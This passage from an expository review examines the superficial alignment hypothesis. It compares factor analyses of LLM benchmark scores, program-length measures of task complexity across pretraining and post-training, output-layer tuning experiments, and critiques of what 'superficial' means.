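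In *Sloth*, Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) applied a version of this method to public leaderboard scores on 12 benchmarks. Their data cover 30 model families, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2, though only 15 had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Three factors gave the best predictions of how larger models in a family would score.

| Factor | Tests with high loadings | Tuned models compared with base models |
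|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | GSM8K, MATH, GPQA, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard, MuSR | Higher in some families, lower in others |
| Knowledge | ARC, HellaSwag, Winogrande | No clear difference |
| Instruction following | IFEval | Much higher in every family plotted |

The paper describes the effect on reasoning as moderately negative in one place and as following no clear rule in another. The effect on instruction following is much clearer and was larger than the effect of model size or of the amount of training text.

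This pattern fits the superficial alignment hypothesis fairly well, because knowledge and reasoning change little or inconsistently with tuning, and the one factor that clearly rises depends on a test of format. A supporter of the multitask-tuning view could accept the same numbers but argue that tuning added a distinct, useful skill.

It is less clear that the third factor is a general skill. IFEval is the only constraint test among the 12 benchmarks, and the only test that Maia Polo and colleagues name as loading heavily on this factor. With only one test, researchers cannot distinguish an ability to follow instructions from anything specific to that test, including practice on its 25 types of constraint. The factor also depends on how many factors the researchers keep. With two, instruction following is combined with the other skills and the effect of tuning is no longer visible, and with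 four, the interpretation also fails.

The equation for skill levels brings another limitation. For any one skill, the level of a model from family i is

$$\theta_i(N, D) = \alpha_i + \beta_1 \ln N + \beta_2 \ln D + \beta_3 (\ln N)(\ln D)$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Maia Polo and colleagues treat the base and tuned versions of a model as two families. Each family has its own starting level α, but all families share the β terms. Tuning can therefore only raise or lower a skill by the same amount at every model size. The equation could not detect what Wei and colleagues reported for FLAN, where tuning helped large models and hurt small ones.

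*AI Cartography* (2026) separates constraint scores in another way, by fitting a general factor to all the tests and then a specific factor to what is left over in each one. The leftover part of MMLU-Pro still rises strongly with model size, whereas the leftover part of IFEval has no significant relation to size after statistical controls. Something other than size must therefore explain the remaining differences in IFEval scores, and tuning is an obvious candidate.

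Even within one test, a model can do well on accuracy and poorly on format. *Metric Calculating Benchmark* (2025) scores final answers separately from format. The reasoning model QwQ got more final answers right than GPT-4o but followed the required format less well than models with about 7 billion parameters.

### Eight factors and human votes

None of the benchmarks in *Sloth* measures preference, but Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) compared factors with human votes in *From Benchmarks to Skills*. They gave 44 tasks to 60 instruction-tuned models, found eight factors, and had two language models suggest names for them. They then checked how each factor related to Chatbot Arena ratings, using the 13 models for which they had both.

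| Relation to Arena ratings | Factors |
|---|---|
| Rewarded | General language understanding; questions in specialised fields |
| Weak | Precision and fidelity; graduate-level reasoning |
| Depends on the prompts | Long documents; instruction following; social and ethical judgement |
| Penalised | Entailment and bias |

Maimon and colleagues think that voters reward fluency and apparent confidence more than qualities that take effort to check, such as exact figures. Zeng and colleagues similarly found that model judges often failed to notice when a polished reply answered the wrong request. Two models with nearly equal Arena ratings (1322 and 1316) had quite different strengths across the eight factors.

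The paper's "instruction following" factor differs from the ability to obey constraints. Maimon and colleagues explain it partly through TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids repeating common falsehoods. The lowest loading they list for the factor is 0.33, which would account for only about a tenth of a task's variance. Two papers can therefore use "instruction following" to describe different skills.

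Overall, preference and task scores agreed quite well. The average of the eight factor scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with Arena ratings, and a plain average of the task scores had a correlation of about 0.86. One task, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, reached 0.97. That figure may partly reflect luck, because with 44 tasks and only 13 models, some task is likely to match the ratings closely by chance. The 0.73 is also uncertain. By the usual approximation, a correlation of that size from 13 models is compatible with a true value between about 0.3 and 0.9.

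All eight factors reappeared with little change when Maimon and colleagues removed 30 per cent of the models at random. But the method assumed that the factors were uncorrelated, so it could not have shown that they rise and fall together. A language model also graded the 19 tasks that required written answers, so some of the task scores depend on that model's judgement.

### One factor for ten benchmarks

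The strongest evidence against separate abilities comes from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), which used a larger sample of 156 models and their scores on ten benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The researchers used parallel analysis, which keeps only factors stronger than those found in random tables of the same size. They found one such factor, which explained 75 per cent of the variance.

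| Benchmark | What it tests | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.943 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 0.926 |
| SciCode | Programming for scientific research | 0.922 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 0.875 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 0.870 |
| IFBench | Unfamiliar verifiable constraints | 0.861 |
| Terminal-Bench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 0.834 |
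| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge and reasoning | 0.825 |
| τ-Bench | Conversations with a simulated user | 0.818 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very difficult expert questions | 0.768 |

The 75 per cent is the average of the ten squared loadings. One of the ten tests, IFBench, is a constraint test. The general factor explains 74 per cent of its variance (0.861<sup>2</sup>), and the other tests do not account for the remaining 26 per cent. The ten include no preference test and no test built around tasks held out of tuning, so the analysis applies to only one of the three measures in the dispute.

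The result seems to contradict *Sloth*, where the constraint test needed its own factor. The choice of models probably explains much of the difference. *Sloth* included base models, which often know about as much as their tuned versions but do far worse on IFEval, and a single general factor cannot describe that pattern. Artificial Analysis mainly ranks models that developers have released for use, nearly all of which have had extensive post-training. Among those, stronger models tend to be better at everything, including following constraints. IFBench's constraints are also harder than IFEval's and may draw more on reasoning.

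### Model size and the meaning of a score

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) explains two conditions that psychologists use to check this. Tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). For example, scores on two mathematics tests should correlate more with each other than with scores on a geography quiz. If all three correlate equally well, the scores are no evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

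By this standard, IFEval and IFBench scores should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with MMLU scores. The correlations in the SOS-Bench paper fit this pattern for preference and fixed-answer tests, but they cover only eight models.

A benchmark's name does not reliably show what it measures. *Benchmark Profiling* (2025) finds that every benchmark it examines draws on a mix of abilities. Performance on LogiQA, which its makers present as a test of logical reasoning, depends most on reasoning about time and everyday causes, and only modestly on deduction.

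The second condition is hard to check because language models differ so much in size. They range from under one billion to hundreds of billions of parameters, and larger ones do better on most tests, so scores for unrelated abilities will correlate. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary in a group of children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age. Kearns argues that the general factor in earlier studies is largely a stand-in for size.

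To test this, Kearns analysed how 4,395 models from a public leaderboard scored on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard. Ordinary factor analysis found a dominant factor that explained 72 per cent of the variance the tests shared, and model size accounted for about 47 per cent of the variation in that factor. Kearns then repeated the analysis with size included as an influence on every ability, and assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly near the level of guessing, faster in the middle and slowly again near the top. The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors now explained 41, 36 and 14 per cent.

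The S-shaped curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and including size changed little. In a version of the thesis's analysis with the curve but without size, the three largest factors explained 41, 37 and 14 per cent, almost the same split as when size was included. This casts doubt on Kearns's conclusion that the general factor was an illusion created by size.

A simpler check in the thesis supports a weaker conclusion. The average rank correlation between the 19 parts was 0.64 before correcting for model size and 0.48 after, so size explains some of the agreement but leaves much of it unexplained. Part of the rest may still come from pretraining, because the number of parameters doesn't measure how much text a model learned from or how good that text was.

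All 19 parts are multiple-choice, so the thesis provides no direct evidence about measures of constraint-following or preference. Its warning about model size still applies to those measures, because any two measures that improve with stronger base models will correlate across a mixed group of models.

### Six invented models

Measures can correlate in this way even when they disagree completely about tuning. Suppose a researcher tunes three base models of increasing strength, each separately on academic tasks and on conversations. The numbers below are invented.

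| Base model | Tuning data | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Academic tasks | 34 | 20 |
| Weak | Conversations | 30 | 26 |
| Medium | Academic tasks | 54 | 40 |
| Medium | Conversations | 50 | 46 |
| Strong | Academic tasks | 74 | 60 |
| Strong | Conversations | 70 | 66 |

For every base model, academic tuning gives the higher accuracy and conversational tuning the higher win rate. To find the correlation over all six models, subtract the average accuracy (52) and the average win rate (43) from each score. Then multiply each model's two differences together and add up the products, which gives 1,564. The squared differences add up to 1,624 for accuracy and 1,654 for win rate, so the correlation is

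$$r = \frac{1564}{\sqrt{1624 \times 1654}} \approx 0.95$$

A factor analyst would conclude that the two measures capture nearly the same thing. When two standardised measures have correlation r, the best single summary of them accounts for (1 + r)/2 of their variance. Here that is 98 per cent, but almost all of the disagreement about tuning is in the remaining 2 per cent.

In each pair of models built on the same base, the model with academic tuning is 2 points above the pair's average in accuracy and 3 points below it in win rate, while the model with conversational tuning is 2 points below in accuracy and 3 points above in win rate. The correlation between accuracy and win rate within pairs is therefore −1.

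The figure of 0.95 also depends on how far apart the base models are in strength. If they were closer, so that the pairs averaged 50, 52 and 54 in accuracy and 41, 43 and 45 in win rate, the same tuning effects would give a correlation of −0.38 over all six models.

The same applies to the 75 per cent that Haznitrama and colleagues report. It describes how scores vary across 156 models that differ in size, age and training, and a narrower group might give a much lower figure. The dispute is about what tuning adds to a given base model, so the relevant comparison is between each base model and its tuned version. The measures could agree about the effect of tuning, or contradict each other in every pair, and a general factor could still dominate the scores across models.

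The general factor gives the pretraining side some support. If pretraining determines most of a model's ability, models should differ mainly in overall ability, and in large mixed samples they do. But newer and larger models usually also receive better tuning, so the factor cannot be attributed to pretraining alone.

A factor analysis suited to the dispute would need many tuned versions of each of several base models, all scored on accuracy, preference and constraints. The researcher would subtract each base model's average from the scores before looking for factors. None of these studies did this. Wang, Ivison and colleagues came closest by tuning a single LLaMA model on 12 different datasets. Across those datasets, the rank correlation between MMLU and AlpacaEval was about −0.1.

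## What remains of the dispute when the measure is held fixed

Scoring the same model on the same test at different stages of its training takes the choice of measure out of the dispute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did this with IFEval and GSM8K. On both tests, pretraining made a good score attainable, and later training made it far easier to attain. Both sides can cite this result, because they disagree about whether a model has an ability when a good score is attainable or only when it is easy to attain.

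### The length of the shortest program

Their measure, task complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program P that reaches a target score δ on a task T. Besides C(T<sub>δ</sub> | θ), the version in which the program can use a model's weights θ, they define one without a model:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \ge \delta \,\}$$

A program that solved 90 per cent of school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it would have to interpret English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic. It could be much shorter if it had access to a language model. The reduction in length is the amount of information the model contains about the task. The superficial alignment hypothesis requires the program to be short when it has access to a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose a maximum length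 or a target score, so they plot the best score they can find at each program length.

### How prompts, examples and weights become programs

Small datasets, small weight changes and prompts are hard to compare, so here each one becomes a Python script plus the material it needs. One kind of script puts a few worked examples before each question. Another trains the model on a set of examples and then uses the trained model. A third adds an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights trained beforehand.

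The script uses the model to compress any text it contains. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes −log<sub>2</sub> p bits, so a token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and one with a probability of 1/1024 takes ten. Each adapter weight usually takes 16 bits. Suppose each example has 200 tokens and the model compresses them to one bit per token. A prompt with three examples then takes 600 bits, a training set of 1,000 examples takes 200,000 bits (25 kilobytes), and an adapter with a million weights takes 16 million bits (2 megabytes).

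A stronger base model can therefore shorten a program in two ways. It may need fewer examples, and each example adds less to the program's length because the model predicts the text better. The work of finding the program doesn't count toward its length, however long the search took, and neither do standard software libraries.

Prompts mostly gave the best scores at the shortest program lengths, training sets at medium lengths and adapters at the longest. Without adaptation, the pretrained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent on GSM8K. A program of only 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2 per cent. One of 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter version's English-to-French score from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU. Most of those bits were the Python script, so the material about the task took up at most about 1,500 bits.

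### One test at three stages of training

The main comparison uses saved versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and of SmolLM3, an open 3-billion-parameter model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues took each model with random weights, after pretraining and after post-training, and applied the same adaptation methods to every version. The table gives their best scores, in per cent, for some of these versions.

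| | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, random weights | 1.1 | 26.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B, pretrained | 67.6 | 68.5 |
| Program length for the pretrained Olmo score | 5 million bits | 25 million bits |
| SmolLM3, pretrained | 58.4 | 49.6 |
| SmolLM3, post-trained | 82.8 | 70.5 |

The IFEval score of 26.6 per cent probably overstates what the version trained from random weights could do. IFEval checks only the constraints, and near-gibberish can avoid commas or stay under a word limit by accident. Such output would rarely pass GSM8K by accident. Even so, pretraining added 42 points on IFEval.

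The pretrained Olmo model needed a program of about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes, to reach its best IFEval score. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) hardly improved the score of either model on either test. Post-training therefore cut the program length needed for a good IFEval score by a factor of roughly 2,500.

Olmo needed five times as much information for constraint-following as for mathematics, whereas one might expect it to need less if constraint-following were merely a matter of format. SmolLM3 needed more for mathematics, and its GSM8K score stopped rising only at about 50 billion bits, roughly the space needed to store all 3 billion of its weights. These amounts are for the best score on each test, though, and 68 per cent on one may not be as hard to reach as 68 per cent on the other.

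Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best scores, by 24 points on GSM8K and 21 on IFEval. If pretraining had already supplied the whole ability, some program should have been able to raise the pretrained version's scores to match. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no such program, which supports the multitask-tuning view, but they may not have searched widely enough.

### What the experiment leaves uncertain

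No procedure can calculate task complexity for every task, so the published program lengths are upper bounds. A shorter program may achieve the same score.

The post-training data for both models also included practice for both tests, GSM8K and IFEval, so a short program may only have to trigger something the model has already practised. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain why the post-trained versions needed such short programs, and they ran two further tasks, translation and natural language inference, to separate out the effect of that practice.

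The comparison also counts the effects of midtraining as effects of post-training. "Pretrained" here means the end of the first training stage, so the post-trained versions had also been through midtraining. SmolLM3's developers used 3.2 trillion tokens in midtraining and long-context training, compared with 37.5 billion unique tokens in post-training. For Olmo 3, the figures were 150 billion and 45 billion. Instruction tuning and preference optimisation may therefore account for only part of the difference, and a supporter of the pretraining side could count some of the rest as evidence for their view.

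The pretrained versions also had help from a heavily post-trained model. IFEval has no training set, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues made one from 15,000 existing prompts that use IFEval's rules. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, which had learned to obey those rules through reinforcement learning, wrote ten answers to each prompt. The researchers kept the correct answers and removed duplicates, which left 37,000 examples. The score of 68.5 per cent therefore shows what a pretrained model can reach with those demonstrations. It is weak evidence of how such a model would handle unfamiliar constraints such as IFBench's, on which many models do much worse.

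### Reachable or easily reached

A supporter of the superficial alignment hypothesis can point out that 3 megabytes is tiny compared with the 23.7 terabytes of text in Olmo 3's pretraining, and argue that the model already had the ability and needed only a small change to show it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes a strong version of this view, holding that no amount of post-training can elicit a capability the model never acquired in pretraining. That is nearly true by definition, since eliciting a capability means drawing out one that is already there. The claim leaves open whether post-training can also create capabilities.

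A supporter of the multitask-tuning view can reply that users send requests rather than 3-megabyte programs. A model that needs thousands of demonstrations of a test's rules before it applies them does not follow instructions in the ordinary sense. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also adapted the model separately for each task, whereas a post-trained model responds to many tasks with one set of weights.

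The same figures can support both readings, as a rough calculation shows. Even a model with random weights could reach 68.5 per cent if the program contained a copy of the pretrained Olmo model and its adaptation. That program would be about 112 billion bits long, since the model has seven billion weights at 16 bits each. Pretraining reduces the necessary program to 25 million bits, and post-training reduces it further to about 10,000.

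| | Bits saved | Program becomes shorter by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | about 112 billion | about 4,500 |
| Later training | about 25 million | about 2,500 |

Pretraining accounts for more than 99.9 per cent of the total when the contributions are measured as differences in bits, but pretraining and instruction tuning contribute similar amounts when they are measured as ratios. The true lengths could be much shorter than these upper bounds, which could change the ratios a lot. More exact lengths would still not settle whether to subtract the lengths or divide them.

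The calculation also shows that "reachable" needs a limit, because a long enough program can reach almost anything. Li and Liu run into the same problem with probabilities, because a language model gives nearly every possible reply some probability above zero and so, strictly, can already produce almost any behaviour. They therefore set a finite budget and distinguish three kinds of behaviour: those that appear under ordinary sampling, those that appear only after many attempts, and those that depend on a chain of unlikely steps.

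Their analysis also shows how a rare behaviour can seem to appear from nowhere. When reinforcement learning rewards reply a more than reply b but keeps the model close to its starting point, the ideal result is

$$\ln\frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \ln\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} + \frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}$$

where p<sub>0</sub> and q are the probabilities before and after training, R is the reward, and a larger β holds the model closer to where it began. Suppose a model obeys an instruction once in 1,000 attempts and otherwise ignores it. The first term on the right is then about −6.9. If the reward term is 9.2, the total is 2.3, and the model now obeys about 91 per cent of the time. To a user this is a new ability. To a researcher who allowed the original model several thousand attempts, it is an old one that has become common.

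The amount of information a model takes in during training might offer a better test than its scores. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before training. They propose adding up how much worse the model predicts each new training answer than the finished model predicts fresh ones:

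$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\, \ell_i - L_{\text{final}} \,\right]$$

Here ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the number of bits needed to encode answer i before the model trains on it, and L<sub>final</sub> is the average number the finished model needs for a new answer. Two models could both start at 5 bits per answer and finish at 1. If the first drops to 1 after a single example, its total is 4 bits. If the second improves by half a bit with each example, its total is 18 bits. The first looks more like elicitation, although the two models have the same scores before and after training.

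Even this would need careful interpretation, because Donoway and colleagues show that one example can sometimes remove a lot of uncertainty about a rule, and that learning a format can cause a sharp early improvement unrelated to learning a capability. They develop the measure with proofs and simplified models and do not apply it to instruction following.

Neither approach yet tests the multitask-tuning view's main claim, which concerns tasks left out of tuning. Researchers could test it by tuning a base model on many tasks other than inference and comparing the program length for inference before and after. A large drop in length would show that broad tuning had made a task left out of tuning easier to reach. Supporters of the hypothesis might still call this elicitation, but it would be the kind of generalisation FLAN's developers had in mind.

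### Changing only the output layer

"Superficial" can also refer to where in the network a change is made. A language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, and its output layer turns those numbers into a score for each possible next token. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) trained only the output layer of the base model LLaMA-2 to imitate the token probabilities of Llama-2-chat. They call what the base model gains superficial knowledge, because the new layer can change which token the model picks but not how the earlier layers process the text.

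The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and of informative, true answers on TruthfulQA.

| Version of LLaMA-2 | GSM8K, 7B | TruthfulQA, 7B | GSM8K, 13B | TruthfulQA, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7 | 34 | 6.6 | 23 |
| With the URIAL prompt | 4.9 | 41 | 17.7 | 50 |
| Tuned on LIMA | 5.8 | 42 | 11.4 | 51 |
| With a new output layer | 14.0 | 66 | 22.6 | 55 |
| Llama-2-chat | 23.0 | 68 | 32.4 | 71 |

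On average, the new output layer recovered 58 per cent of the chat model's gain in mathematics and 78 per cent of its gain in truthfulness. It matched the chat model in avoiding toxic replies and refusing harmful requests. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is largely but not entirely superficial.

In one of their examples, a customer buys three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen small cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and ignored the quantities. With the new output layer, it imitated the chat model's way of setting out an answer, beginning "To find the total cost", and this led it to a better method. It worked out each subtotal correctly but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. Llama-2-chat gave the right total, $694.

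The experiment does not test instruction following itself, whether by preference judgments or by constraint checks. Its comparison with LIMA and URIAL is also uneven, because Chen and colleagues trained the output layer on questions from the same four collections they used for testing, while LIMA's examples and URIAL's prompt are general.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to define knowledge as superficial only if changing the output layer alone can bring it out. When they trained only that layer of Olmo 3 7B on GSM8K, the resulting program was longer and less accurate than the best ones they had found. Output layers are also large. LLaMA-2-7B's has about 131 million weights, which would take up some 2 billion bits.

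The objection is sound if "superficial" means needing little information, but Chen and colleagues set out to measure something slightly different. A prompt of a few hundred bytes can start a long calculation that uses every layer of the network, so tuning for mathematics could need changes deep in the network and still add very little information. The two groups used the same test, GSM8K, but reached different conclusions because they mean different things by "superficial". They also used different base models.

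### Lambert's objection to "superficial"

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about post-training, accepts much of the pretraining side's account but rejects the hypothesis. In an essay for Interconnects, *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (2025), he compares a base model to the chassis and engine a Formula 1 team starts a season with. The team then gains most of its speed by improving the aerodynamics and other systems. Similarly, new post-training raised the average benchmark score of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model, from 35 to 48 with most of its pretraining unchanged.

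Part of the critique concerns the choice of measure. A few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on what Lambert calls a narrow set of evaluations, including AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. These all rely on preferences or a model judge, and the gains do not always carry over to harder capabilities. On this account, *LIMA* was right that a small dataset can have a large effect but drew the wrong general lesson from it.

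The rest of the critique would still apply if the measure were held fixed. Through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, base models can learn to write out long chains of reasoning, and they then score higher on a range of reasoning tests. Long reasoning changes which problems the model can solve, even though it may look like a style of writing. Lambert thinks that most of these behaviours were already latent in the base model, but still argues that the change is "far from 'superficial'".

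Vergara-Browne and colleagues group Lambert with Raghavendra and colleagues as critics who take the hypothesis to mean that performance should level off after a little tuning. This description fits Lambert's essay only loosely. Lambert stresses that more data usually helps, and cites Raghavendra and colleagues' work as evidence that post-training can teach new skills. But Lambert also says that most of the gain from a mathematics dataset of 14 million examples came early in training, and takes this as support for elicitation. Lambert mainly objects that "superficial" is the wrong word for drawing out an ability that was hard to use.

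In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert now expects even the elicitation account to hold only for lighter post-training. DeepSeek used about 147,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for R1, or 5 per cent of the total for pretraining and reinforcement learning combined, and a single experiment on such methods can now take between 10,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours. As developers put more compute into post-training, it becomes less safe to assume that it only brings out what pretraining supplied. Compute is an imperfect guide, however, because a search that uses a lot of it can still change the model only slightly.

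### Other differences between the early studies

The early studies also used base models of very different strength. T0 began as an 11-billion-parameter T5, while LIMA began as a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. In Chen and colleagues' results, the URIAL prompt raised the GSM8K score by about 1 point for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and by 11 points for the 13-billion-parameter version. The hypothesis could therefore describe LIMA's base model well and T0's poorly. Task complexity can reflect this difference because it is defined for one particular set of weights.

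Researchers also prompted the untuned models differently. FLAN's base model received prompts suited to next-token prediction, T0's received the same instructions as the tuned model, and *LIMA* included no untuned comparison. These choices could affect how much of the improvement was credited to tuning, since a few hundred bits of prompt or training data can raise the largest Olmo model's GSM8K score by more than 40 points. In Vergara-Browne and colleagues' framework, anything added to a minimal prompt counts towards the length of the program, so any extra help given to one base model shows in the result.

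The target score also makes a large difference. *LIMA* said that a small dataset could "sufficiently" tune a model but named no score. *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, an online critique, concedes that the intended standard may have been low, such as responding safely 80 per cent of the time. For Olmo 3 32B, the 4,358-bit program was enough for 72.2 per cent on GSM8K, but the program that reached 78.4 per cent had about 1.2 million bits, making it some 275 times as long. Two researchers could use the same model and test and still disagree about whether a little tuning is enough, if one wanted 70 per cent and the other 78.
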